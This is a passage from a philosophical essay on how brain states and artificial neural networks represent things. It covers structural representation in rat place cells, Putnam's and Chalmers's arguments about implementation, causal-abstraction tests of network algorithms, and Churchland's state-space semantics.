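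Other philosophers explain P's content by what P does inside the system. Wherever the rat is, P's firing can activate other cells and help steer the rat towards its water. But many things have a causal role without representing anything. Morgan discusses William Ramsey's example of the infrared sensor in an automatic tap. The sensor turns on the water, just as the handle of an ordinary tap does, and nobody thinks the handle represents hands. Also, if only P's role inside the brain determines its content, then the same circuit would have the same content in very different surroundings, which Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment challenges.

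A third approach appeals to history. Fred Dretske held that a state represents a condition if natural selection or learning has given the state a function because it responds to that condition. Frogs have cells that respond to small dark moving dots, presumably because such cells helped their ancestors catch bugs. If a frog snaps at a pellet, the cells' response is an error because they were not selected for catching pellets. Similarly, P could have acquired the function of marking the corner as the rat learned its way around, and P's response to a smell would then be an error.

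But history can leave more than one answer open. The things the frogs' ancestors caught were at once bugs, food and small dark moving things, so it isn't obvious which of these the cells stand for. Ramsey also objected that a response can be useful without being a representation. For example, someone might plant a tree so that its shadow falls on a bench in the afternoon. She relies on how the shadow depends on the sun, but she wants shade, not information about where the sun is.

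The remaining answer is structural. Cells that fire in neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so the pattern of activation among the cells matches the pattern of nearness among the places. P stands for the corner because P's position among the cells matches the corner's position among the places, much as Carnap identified a station by its position in the railway network.

These answers can be combined, and Dretske's already uses both causes and history. They may also answer different questions. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, distinguishes why a state represents anything at all from why it represents one thing in particular. The tap example raises the first question, and the example of the smell that sets off P raises the second.

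### From resemblance to structural representation

The idea that mental states represent things by resembling them is very old, and so is the objection that a mental image of an orange isn't orange. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman published a version they called second-order isomorphism, which avoids this objection. The brain states for an orange, a tangerine and a plum can represent the fruits without being round or coloured, as long as relations among the states match relations among the fruits. For example, the states for the orange and the tangerine would be more alike than either is to the state for the plum.

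Robert Cummins applied a similar idea to computation in 1989. Facchin illustrates it with a computer whose state corresponds to the goods in a shop and whose input corresponds to the goods sold. If the shop has twelve shirts and sells five, the computer subtracts five from twelve and moves to the state for seven. Its change of state parallels the change in the shop, so the shopkeeper can use it to simulate her stock. In 1996 Cummins defended a view on which a representation is more like an ordinary map, a single object whose parts are arranged like the parts of what it represents.

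Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie stated the condition more exactly in 2004. A vehicle, their term for the physical thing that does the representing, structurally resembles its target if we can pair some of its parts one to one with parts of the target in a way that preserves a relation among them. They also wanted to explain how content could affect behaviour. A map's shape, for example, determines what the map depicts and also affects where its user goes. In their theory, as in Paul Churchland's state-space semantics, the relevant structure belongs to the whole range of activity a network can produce.

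In 2007, Ramsey argued that anyone who calls a brain state a representation has to show that it does a job only a representation could do. In one of his examples, a toy car has an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the steering wheel, which keeps the car on an S-shaped road. Ramsey thought the groove does a representation's job because the car uses it in place of the road, but that a detector does not, because it only responds when something is present. He believed most theories of neural networks describe only detectors, and concluded that if those theories succeed, cognitive scientists will have stopped explaining behaviour by representations, even if they keep using the word.

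Paweł Gładziejewski turned the comparison with maps into four conditions, which many philosophers now use:

1. The vehicle has a structure similar to the target's.
2. This similarity guides the system's actions, so that a better match makes success more likely.
3. The vehicle can do this even when the target isn't affecting it, as a map of Tokyo helps someone in Buenos Aires to plan a trip.
4. The system can detect errors, as we do when a map keeps leading us astray.

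Ramsey's toy car seems to fail the fourth condition. If we put in the wrong groove, the car drives off the road and cannot detect the cause.

### Newman's objection in the brain

A structural theory of content has to deal with Newman's objection. Suppose five place cells form a row in which each cell activates its neighbors, and the rat lives in a corridor with five places in a row. The cells and the places share a structure, but Newman's method gives any five stars the same structure. We can pair each star with a cell and call two stars "linked" if their cells are neighbors. If sharing a structure were enough for representation, the cells would represent the stars just as well as they represent the corridor.

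Even if we allow only real nearness between places in the corridor, two pairings remain. A could stand for the west end or the east end, because reversing the row doesn't change which places are near each other. A side passage near one end would break this symmetry, but an animal in a plain corridor can presumably still tell which end it is at.

Morgan makes a similar point about a map of the New York subway. Its pattern of connections might match that of some neurons in your brain, yet the map doesn't represent your neurons. The people who make and use the map settle what it is about. Ramsey suggested that a scientist's question settles what a rat's inner map is about in a similar way. If she wants to explain how the rat finds its way home, the map represents the rat's surroundings. This makes the scientist the outside reader, and Morgan replies that rats' maps would then have had no definite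 content until scientists studied them.

Nelson Goodman pointed out that resemblance also has the wrong logical properties. Everything resembles itself, and if one thing resembles another, the second resembles the first. But a portrait does not represent itself, and its sitter does not represent the portrait. The psychologist Randy Gallistel's theory addresses both problems by adding causal conditions. An inner system represents an outer one if there is a structure-preserving mapping between them, if changes in the outer system cause the inner changes that maintain this mapping, and if the inner system guides behaviour towards the outer one. The stars do not meet these conditions because they have no effect on the rat's place cells. The corridor affects the cells, but the cells do not affect the corridor in the same way, so the relation runs in only one direction.

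### Correspondences that a system can exploit

The philosopher Nicholas Shea's remedy is to count only the relations that a system can use. He calls a structural match exploitable if the relations among the internal states systematically affect later processing and the corresponding relations in the world matter to the system's tasks.

This restriction excludes the stars, because "linking" two stars doesn't help a rat find its food sooner. Nearness between places does matter, since a short route saves time. The restriction also applies inside the brain, where two place cells are related in many ways. The relation that counts is the tendency of one cell to activate another. Their distance apart in the tissue doesn't count. Artiga points out in *Understanding Structural Representations* that cells close together in the hippocampus are no more likely to stand for nearby places than two cells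 chosen at random.

In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea (2023) defines a structural representation as a complex representation in which a relation between the parts represents a relation between the things those parts represent. For example, when a rat plans a route, its place cells can fire in a chain while it isn't moving. When one cell in the chain activates another, this represents that the places the two cells represent are near each other.

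Suppose a rat can get from its nest to some food through places a and b, or through c, d and e. The chain of cells for the first route has three steps (nest to a, a to b, b to food), and the chain for the second has four. If all steps cover about the same distance, a mechanism that selects the shorter chain also selects the shorter route. If someone puts a wall between b and the food but the cell for b still activates the cell for the food, the rat's brain wrongly represents a short, open path from b to the food, and the rat runs into the wall.

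Some evidence supports this picture. Before a rat runs along a track, its place cells sometimes fire in the same order as they will during the run. Researchers call this preplay. It is still a hypothesis that rats compare such chains and choose the shortest, and Shea notes several other proposals about how the brain uses the connections among place cells to find a route.

By contrast, Shea denies that the honeybee's dance is a structural representation. A bee that has found nectar waggles more times the further away the nectar is, and the angle of the dance indicates the direction. Dances with similar numbers of waggles therefore stand for similar distances. Shea calls such signals organized. Vervet monkeys, by comparison, have separate alarm calls for eagles, snakes and leopards, and no rule connects the sounds to the predators. A rule like the bees' is useful because one mechanism can handle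 every distance, including distances that no bee had to signal while the dance was evolving.

But the other bees respond to the number of waggles in a single dance. According to Shea, they never compare two dances, so the fact that one dance has more waggles than another has no effect on what they do and doesn't represent anything. He says the same about neurons whose firing rates stand for numbers of objects. A third neuron can add the rates of two others without responding to the relation between them.

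This verdict depends on how bees behave. If a bee watched two dances and flew to the nearer source because it had compared them, the relation between the dances would affect its behaviour and could have content by Shea's definition. So his distinction is testable, which is a strength, but we can't classify a signal just by looking at its pattern.

Shea answers Newman by restricting which relations count, as Carnap did with founded relations and Lewis with natural ones. Shea's restriction is easier to justify because it comes from what the animal's brain responds to and what the animal needs to do. But his answer is no longer purely structural, because it relies on causes and on tasks, and he explains tasks partly by what selection or learning has stabilized. The plain corridor also shows that we still need the cells' ordinary responses, since we can tell which end A stands for only from its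 firing when the rat is at the west end. Facts other than structure therefore help to determine which places a brain represents, even though structure explains how it can represent the relations between them.

### Are maps different from detectors?

Morgan argues that Ramsey's contrast between structural representations and detectors disappears once both are defined carefully. Fruit flies have neurons whose activity varies with temperature, so relations among the neurons' states match relations among temperatures. Temperature causes this match, and the fly uses it to avoid heat. The neurons are detectors, but they also satisfy all three of Gallistel's conditions. Morgan adds that plants have mechanisms that satisfy these conditions too, so structural representations aren't distinctively mental. Nirshberg and Shapiro later defended a similar conclusion about detectors.

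Artiga thinks the two sides mean different things by "using" a structure. His example is a cell in a cricket's ear that detects the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off, and that ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of background noise. The relation "50 times faster" then corresponds to the relation "20,000 times higher", and in a weak sense the cricket relies on this match. But if we changed the cell to fire 100 times faster when on, and it still switched on at the right moments, the cricket would escape just as often. The cricket therefore uses the two states but not the relation between them.

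The general test is to change how well the relations match while keeping everything else the same. If the animal does worse when the match is worse, that is some evidence that it exploits the match. A light-sensitive cell with many levels of activity also seems to fail this test, because we could replace its levels with any others as long as each still corresponded to one brightness and had the same effects.

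Artiga describes five definitions of structural representation, each stricter than the one before:

| What the system has to do | An example that qualifies |
|---|---|
| Use states whose structure matches the target's | The cricket's bat detector |
| Use the relations between the states as well | A bee's learned link between yellow and nectar |
| Contain a component that responds to those relations | Neurons that detect when other neurons fire in step |
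| Perform various mathematical operations on the states | An insect that compares a view with a remembered one |
| Do this offline, without current input from the target | A rat's place cells during planning |

The second definition is still broad, as the bee example shows. If a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, bees there may learn to associate pink with nectar. This association doesn't match any lasting connection between colour and food, so when the paint washes off, these bees do worse than bees that learned about yellow sunflowers. The match between relations therefore matters to the bees' success, even though the mechanism may be no more than two linked detectors.

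The third definition is closest to Shea's. Artiga illustrates it with a hypothesis about how the brain tracks which features belong together. If someone sees a yellow circle and a green square, the neurons for yellow and for roundness may fire in step, and other neurons may detect this and treat the two features as belonging to one object. The relation between the states, firing in step, has a constant meaning, and other neurons respond to it.

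Artiga raises two difficulties with falling back on the stricter definitions. First, added requirements such as offline use may themselves be what makes the state a representation, since standing for something absent is one of the most characteristic things representations do. Second, the requirements don't regularly occur together, so a definition that combines them may not pick out a single natural kind. For example, an internal clock can keep time for days without light, though it is otherwise much like a detector.

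The first difficulty is serious for explaining what makes a state a representation, but less so for explaining what the state represents, a question Artiga sets aside. A chain of place cells may count as a representation because the rat uses it offline, but it can guide the rat to the food only if it matches the route. The second difficulty is a reason to say which kind of use we mean, but it doesn't show that any kind is unimportant.

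Facchin divides the cases differently, into four kinds of structural representation. A city map is one object whose parts are arranged like the parts of the city. A thermometer is in only one state at a time, and its match with temperature holds across all the states it could be in. A detector may also match its target over time, by switching on and off as the target comes and goes. The fourth kind is Cummins's simulations. In 2021 Facchin argued that detectors satisfy the first two of Gładziejewski's conditions for maps. He now calls that argument wrongheaded because a single thermometer reading has no parts that correspond to parts of the temperature, though he does not deny that detectors share a structure with what they detect.

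A chain of place cells is like a map in this respect, because it is one complex event with several cells as its parts. Morgan is right that detectors and maps both depend on a match of structure. In a thermometer, the match explains why each reading is correct, but in a planning rat it also explains how the brain can extract information about one place's relation to another.

### Has anyone observed one in a brain?

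If such structures are real parts of the brain, neuroscientists should be able to find them. *Neural Representations Unobserved* examines the candidates and concludes that none meets Gładziejewski's conditions. A single neuron's response has no obvious parts that could correspond to parts of a target. Maps in the cortex look more promising. In the area that processes touch, for example, neighbouring neurons mostly respond to neighbouring parts of the body.

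But the layout may not guide what the animal does. Neurons affect behaviour through their inputs, outputs and connections, so if we could move them without changing any of these, the animal should behave as before. In a 2016 experiment by Hartmann and colleagues, infrared sensors sent signals to the touch area of rats' brains. Some sensors were connected in an order that fitted the body map, and others were not. All the rats eventually learned to discriminate the lights, although they learned faster when the order fitted. The result isn't conclusive, because changing the connections also changed which sensors sent signals to which neurons. Still, the argument about position is convincing, and Artiga reaches a similar conclusion about the visual cortex, where the layout may simply save energy by keeping connections short.

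Place cells avoid this problem because activation, unlike position, affects what happens next. Facchin objects that place cells don't pair off one to one with places. Suppose cell P responds to the corner and also to the smell of bananas. When P activates the cell for the door, it is unclear whether this represents that the corner is near the door or that the smell is. He allows that a map can be slightly inaccurate, but he thinks that if nearly every cell responds to several things, there is no longer a match. He also argues that if we don't know what the cells are supposed to match, we can't tell whether a better match would help the rat.

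We can test the possible targets separately, however. Experimenters could change which cells activate which, so that the pattern fits the layout of the places better or worse, and see whether the rat chooses a different route. They could then do the same for smells. If only the fit with places affected the rat's choice, we would have a reason to say that the cells represent places during planning, even if other things also make them fire. Similarly, drivers take a fuel gauge to measure fuel, even though its needle may also move when the car climbs a hill.

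Facchin's choice of evidence also favours his conclusion. He concentrates on how neurons respond to outside stimuli and largely sets aside activity that starts within the brain, because he thinks we have no reliable way to connect it with a target. Yet Shea's best example, preplay, is activity of that kind, and researchers can at least partly connect it with a target by comparing the order in which cells fire before a run with the order during it. This doesn't prove that the rat uses the chain to choose its route, so Facchin is right that the case for structural representation is incomplete. But the lack of proof is weaker evidence for his claim that nobody has observed a plausible candidate.

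Bechtel (2016) argues that neuroscientists who study navigation are serious when they talk about representations, because their research aims to identify these representations and find out how the brain constructs and uses them. That is a good reason not to dismiss such talk as a figure of speech. But scientists can be committed to representations without having shown that those representations meet any particular philosopher's definition.

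### Do the contents explain behaviour?

Even if place cells form a structural representation, its content might contribute nothing to an explanation of what the rat does. Many philosophers of neuroscience think that we explain an ability by describing a mechanism, which is a set of parts and how they work together. Matej Kohar argued in 2023 that structural contents have no place in such an explanation. The place cells are part of the mechanism, but their resemblance to the corridor is a relation between the brain and something outside it. When the rat plans a route, the places are not affecting its brain at that moment, and when the rat is wrong, the resemblance doesn't hold. On this view, the cells' firing explains the rat's behavior without the resemblance, and it would have the same effects if the corridor had disappeared.

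Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski had defended the opposite view in 2017. They used an account of causation on which one thing is a cause of another if changing the first would change the second. If we made the match between the cells and the corridor worse, the rat would reach its food less often, so the match is a cause of the rat's success.

Whether this answers Kohar depends on what we want to explain. The shape of a key and the force of a hand explain how the key moves, but to explain why it opens one door and not another, we have to mention how it fits the lock. Similarly, the activity of the rat's neurons may fully explain why its legs move, but it can't by itself explain why those movements bring the rat to the food. If Kohar is right that a mechanism includes only what is inside the animal, then a mechanism alone can't explain successful behaviour.

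## Does causal structure rule out accidental interpretations?

When we say that a rat's brain compares two routes, we are saying that it carries out a certain procedure. Shea counts only relations that affect later processing, so he relies on causes to separate this claim from far-fetched ones. This approach works only if an object's causal structure limits which procedures it carries out. In 1988 Putnam argued that it hardly limits them, because any ordinary object goes through the steps of any procedure we choose.

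### Putnam's rock

Putnam gave the argument in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. It concerns finite automata, which are abstract machines with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. His example has two states, A and B, and each leads to the other. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains how a rock would run this automaton from 12:00 to 12:07:

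1. Divide the time into seven intervals of one minute.
2. Let s1 be the collection of all the exact physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Radiation from outside keeps changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same state twice, and the collections don't overlap.
3. Define physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and b as "s2 or s4 or s6".
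4. Let a correspond to A, and b to B.

The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, the same sequence as the automaton. The method works for any automaton without inputs and any object that is never in the same state twice. So if running the right automaton were enough for having a mind, rocks would have minds.

Newman made up a relation to link a fixed set of things, so naming the relation was enough to stop his proof. It doesn't stop Putnam's, because Putnam uses a real relation, "comes next", and makes up the states instead. Being free to group states as we like lets us produce the required structure, just as being free to choose pairs did in Newman's proof.

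We might object that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is not a natural state. Chalmers does not use this objection, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could do the job. (His later structuralism does rely on natural properties.)

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects instead that the rock's transitions are accidental. Putnam's mapping gives us no reason to think that the rock would still have gone from b to a if someone had kicked it at 12:03. To implement the automaton, an object has to go into the right next state however it reached its present one.

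An automaton's rules also cover states that it may never enter. If one rule is that C leads to D, but the automaton never enters C, Putnam's mapping matches no physical state to C. The mapping captures one run of the automaton, but not what the automaton would have done from a different state.

These demands are easy to meet. Chalmers imagines an object that contains a clock, which steps through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We match the clock's states to A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and to C, D and whatever follows when it is at 2. Then if the object had been in a state matched to C, it would have gone into one matched to D. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs.

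Accidental interpretations are harder to find for automata with inputs, because the next state depends on the input and a clock's state does not. But if the object also records every input, we can match each possible record to the state the automaton would have reached. In one of Chalmers's examples, two machines receive numbers. The first always outputs zero. The second works out whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. If we add a dial and a record of inputs to the first machine, it implements the second, even though it never tests whether a number is prime.

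This machine lacks parts that affect one another in the right way. Chalmers therefore turns to automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the rules must hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never arise in practice.

This blocks the trick with the record. Suppose each of three regions keeps its own record of the inputs. In the automaton, the next value of the first component may depend on the other two. But the first region's record grows in the same way whatever the other regions contain, so some combinations of states will lead to the wrong value.

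The trick would work if every region copied the records of all three at every step. But the records would triple in length each time, becoming about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after a hundred steps. No such object could exist in practice. Chalmers thinks that even an imaginary one should not count, and suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he does not work out what "uniform" means.

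He also suspects that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since computers move data around their memory as space becomes free. But if we drop the requirement altogether and let each component depend on the state of the whole object, any object that implements the corresponding automaton without components will also implement the one with components. This matters for neural networks, which often spread one variable over many units.

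Some philosophers deny that unused possibilities can matter so much. Tim Maudlin asked in 1989 whether blocking an idle connection could change a system's conscious experience, and Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* is a rejoinder to Chalmers. The worry is serious for theories that base consciousness on computation, but it has less force when we only want to know which procedure a device follows. A calculator stuck showing 4 is not adding 2 and 2, and we know this because it would also show 4 if we entered 3 and 5.

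Even on Chalmers's account, one object usually implements many automata, some more detailed than others. He accepts this because whether the object implements a particular automaton is still objective.

### Swapping activations in a network

Neuroscientists can rarely test what a brain would have done in a state it was never in, but researchers can set any unit in an artificial network to any value. In an *interchange intervention*, they use values that the network itself produces. They run the network on one input, called the base, and on another, called the source. Then they run the network on the base again, but give one or more units the activations they had in the source run. The rest of the network computes as usual.

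Researchers use these swaps to test whether an algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that there is a mapping from the network to the algorithm under which the two agree even when we intervene on both. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose to define implementation this way in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The condition is τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)), where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions. We must get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it.

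For example, a small network can compute exclusive-or. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden units, h1 and h2, each add up the inputs, but h1 turns on if the total is above 0.5, and h2 only if it is above 1.5. So h1 is on when at least one input is 1, and h2 when both are. The output unit subtracts h2 from h1 and turns on if the result is above 0.5.

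It seems obvious that the network works out whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and then outputs 1 for "at least one but not both". But another algorithm works out the same two things and outputs 1 if the two answers differ. The algorithms agree on every possible input:

| h1 | h2 | Inputs that produce this | Network's output | "At least one but not both" | "The answers differ" |
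|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0,0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0,1 and 1,0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last row distinguishes them, and no input produces it, but an interchange intervention does. We take 0,0 as the base and 1,1 as the source, and copy only the value of h2 from the source into the base. The output unit then receives 0 minus 1 and stays off, which matches the first algorithm but not the second.

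Some swaps are less informative. If the base is 1,1 and the source is 1,0, copying h2 turns the output on. This supports the claim that h2 plays the role of "both", but the two algorithms predict the same result, so the swap can't distinguish between them.

A third algorithm would check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds. We can rule this out without any swaps. The inputs 0,1 and 1,0 put the hidden units in the same state, so no mapping from that state could recover which check succeeded.

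### Too many explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a slightly larger network, with two hidden layers of three units each, on exclusive-or. It was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give all the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits, then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or". They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

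They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and looking for units that could implement them. Both algorithms passed every interchange test in the same network, and there were 159 ways to map them onto it.

The 45,543 interpretations are less worrying than the 159 mappings. A network may have many sufficient circuits because some of its parts are redundant. The interpretations also had to fit only the network's ordinary computation, not its behaviour after swaps. The 159 mappings passed the swap test and still did not settle which algorithm the network used.

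The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of their networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but going beyond four gates did not reduce them significantly further. These networks are tiny and their tasks are simple. Larger ones might allow fewer interpretations, but we would need evidence to assume so.

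All these mappings match a variable in the algorithm to a particular group of units. Researchers often allow a wider range of mappings, because training tends to spread a variable over units that also do other things. They first recombine the activations into new quantities and then match those quantities to the algorithm's variables.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what follows if any reversible recombination will do. Under certain assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, provided we intervene only with values that some input, or an earlier swap, could produce. Two of the assumptions explain most of the result. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and in every layer some pattern of activations must lead to each possible output. (The others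 are that the possible inputs are countable, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that it performs the task correctly.)

If a layer preserves the whole input, the mapping can compute the correct value of any variable in the algorithm from that layer's activations. If every output can also be produced by some set of activations, the mapping can turn a swapped value into activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The mapping is then doing the computation that is attributed to the network. This does not apply to the small exclusive-or network, because the inputs 0,1 and 1,0 produce the same hidden activations, so its hidden layer does not preserve the whole input.

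The proof relies on letting each new quantity depend on a whole layer, which Chalmers wanted to exclude with his separate regions. Geiger and colleagues regard the result as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. These mappings give the right answer after every permitted swap, whereas Putnam's mapping failed to cover what else the rock would have done.

Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such mappings in practice. They used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names.

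With a flexible mapping, the models gave the answer the algorithm predicted after 100% of swaps, even when their weights were random. The two smallest models could not do the task even after training, but the mapping could still align them with the algorithm. These scores therefore don't measure how the models complete sentences.

In another experiment, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of items were alike, in that both pairs matched or neither did. With simple mappings, Sutter and colleagues found that the accuracy of the swaps fell in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were easier to find earlier in the network. With flexible mappings, this difference between layers disappeared. Accuracy for one algorithm stayed at about 50% under every mapping, which they attribute to the limited capacity of the mappings they trained. So a mapping that exists in theory may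 be hard to find, but this does little to rule out accidental interpretations when other misleading mappings are easy to find.

### Which mappings should count?

The most common restriction is to allow only linear mappings, which read a variable from weighted sums of activations. This makes sense because the next layer usually begins by computing weighted sums too, so it can easily use information in that form. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier search in a network trained on the task with two pairs. No group of units matched the algorithm that judges each pair and then compares the results, but rotating a hidden layer's activations, which is a linear mapping, was enough to reveal it.

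Linear mappings also gave more plausible results in the largest Pythia model Sutter and colleagues tested, working poorly before training and improving roughly as the model learned the task. But they were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even a linear mapping may learn part of the task. Allowing only linear mappings can also exclude variables that a network uses, because some small networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols in a way that no linear mapping can recover.

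Simplicity doesn't settle the matter either. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, it did not single out one explanation, and they ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it involves one more unit.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network has a unique underlying explanation. A proposed explanation is faithful to this one only if it gives the right output and its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. This standard is reasonable, but a step such as "the second pair match" is a statement, and an activation is a list of numbers. We need a mapping to compare them, so we still have to decide which mappings to allow.

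Geiger and colleagues take a different approach, which they illustrate with a circuit for the task with two pairs. One part records whether the first pair match. Another computes the final answer directly from all four items. No part records whether the second pair match, but we can work this out by comparing the two parts. Many people would deny that this circuit judges each pair and then compares the results. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that it implements this algorithm, because their definition lets us predict and control what the circuit does. But they don't think every implementation explains much.

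Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation also predicts what a system will do with new inputs. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If she does it by judging each pair and comparing the results, she should also be able to do it with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. If she can't, we were wrong about what she had learned. They cite work in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how a language model would handle changes to a task, such as a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

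The flexible mappings of Sutter and colleagues failed a test of this kind. A mapping trained on sentences with one set of names did badly on sentences with different names. Requiring mappings to work on new inputs is the most useful restriction because it does not assume how a network stores information. But it needs a standard for how new the inputs must be, since some of the same group's mappings did generalize to test items similar to their training items. It also can't help much with exclusive-or, which has only four possible inputs.

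### Steering along a curve

Restricting mappings to straight directions would be a mistake if networks arrange information along curves. Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work, describes an experiment on this in *The World Inside Neural Networks*. The company's researchers trained a network on a simple simulation of a car in a valley. The network received an image of the car and a command to accelerate left or right, and had to predict the next image.

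The activations for different positions of the car lay along a curve, with nearby positions close together. This alone doesn't show that the network uses the curve. So the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the activations, moved the activations along it, and let the rest of the network produce an image. The car moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled. Sometimes the straight line crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the position corresponding to that part.

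The experiment is good evidence that later computation depends on where an activation lies on the curve, and that the space around the curve is mostly useless to the network. It is weaker evidence that the network uses the *relations* between points. A network that produced the right image for each point separately would also show a smoothly moving car. Shea's exploitable correspondence requires the network to use those relations, for example by comparing two points to work out how far apart the positions are. Goodfire also describes only one simple model and does not report how often the steering worked.

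### What is the algorithm about?

Causal tests exclude the rock. With reasonable limits on the mappings, they also exclude most accidental interpretations of a network, though perhaps not all. If they left only one algorithm, would we know what the network's states represent?

We can connect the small exclusive-or network to the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase, so that a lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up. The unit h1 then seems to stand for "at least one switch is up". If we instead connect the network to the voting buttons of two judges, and the lamp to a sign that reads "disagreement", h1 seems to stand for "at least one judge voted yes". Each interchange intervention gives the same result in both cases.

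Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the inputs and outputs already have content. They can then explain how the units in between acquire theirs. For example, if two inputs represent faces, a unit can represent that the faces have the same expression if it is on when those inputs match and the network uses it to reach its answer. This is an achievement for causal structure, but it doesn't explain where the content of the inputs and outputs comes from.

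Even the names of the logic gates depend on how we read the inputs. We said that h1 computes "or" because we took 1 to mean that a switch was up. If 1 means that a switch is down, the same network has h1 on unless both inputs are 1, so h1 computes "not both". Shagrir argues in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that because one system can implement several computations at once, we have to identify computational states by their content. If he is right, we can't first find the algorithm and then ask what it is about.

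A related problem is explaining how a network can misrepresent something. Suppose a network correctly judges whether pairs match, except for one pair. An algorithm with that exception built in fits the network perfectly. Under that algorithm, the network made no mistake, just as McCulloch and Pitts's neuron made no mistake if it stood for "heat or brief cold". Geiger and colleagues conclude that a state inside the network can misrepresent only if we sometimes prefer an algorithm that fits less well. They suggest that we might prefer the simpler algorithm, without the exception, because it better predicts what the network will do, or because a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. The second reason depends on something outside the network.

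## How much can be read off a network's internal relations?

Geiger and colleagues took the content of a network's inputs and outputs for granted. We might not need to if every state of a network has its own place among the other states. We could then work out what each state stands for from its relations to the others, much as Carnap put the names back on his railway map. Artificial networks are a good place to try this because researchers can measure all their internal relations and already know what each network has learned to do.

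### Meaning as a place in a space

Suppose a layer of a network has three units. We can treat their activations at any moment as the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. Inputs that the network treats alike usually produce points close together. In 1989 Paul Churchland argued that distances in such a space capture similarity of meaning, so that a state gets its content from its position in the space. His critics, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, called this view state-space semantics.

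In Churchland's early version, each axis had its own meaning. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) reproduces one of Churchland's examples, a colour space in which each axis stands for a range of wavelengths. A colour's content is then how much of each range it contains.

Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that comparing thoughts by their positions in a neural state space works only within one brain. No two people have the same neurons with the same connections, so your space and mine have different axes, and probably different numbers of them. To compare your thought about dogs with mine, we would first have to know which of your axes mean the same as which of mine, but sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

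Churchland replied in 1998 by giving up the meaningful axes. On his revised view, a point's content depends on where it lies relative to the other points. Townsend describes Churchland's example of two imaginary networks that sort faces into four families, the Hatfields, Andersons, Wilsons and McCoys. In each network, we average each family's points to find its typical face, then join the four averages with lines to form a solid with six edges. The two solids may differ in position and orientation, but if their edges match, the networks represent the families in the same way.

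Churchland thought there would generally be only one way to fit two such solids together. This is true only if the solids have no symmetries. If all six edges were the same length, each of the 24 ways of pairing the corners would fit equally well, and we could not tell which corner stood for the Hatfields and which for the McCoys.

### Correlating the distances

Churchland took his evidence from Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who had found a way to compare differently built networks. They published the method in a 1998 conference paper, *How Can I Know What You Think?*, and at greater length in 2000.

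To compare two networks, we show both the same inputs and measure the distance between every pair of resulting points in each. With three colours there are three distances. If they are 1, 4 and 5 in one network and 2, 8 and 10 in the other, the two lists are proportional, so their correlation is 1. It doesn't matter that one network's distances are twice as large, or that the networks may have different numbers of units. If the correlation were near 0, the distances in one network wouldn't help us predict those in the other.

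Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network has 196,251 distances, one for each pair of samples. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to species with different sense organs. Three of these encodings contained the amount of light a sample reflected at 12 wavelengths, written as decimals, binary digits, or bumps of activity spread over several units. The fourth, called sequential, contained only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627. Since the list was sorted by colour, this number carried some information about the correct colour.

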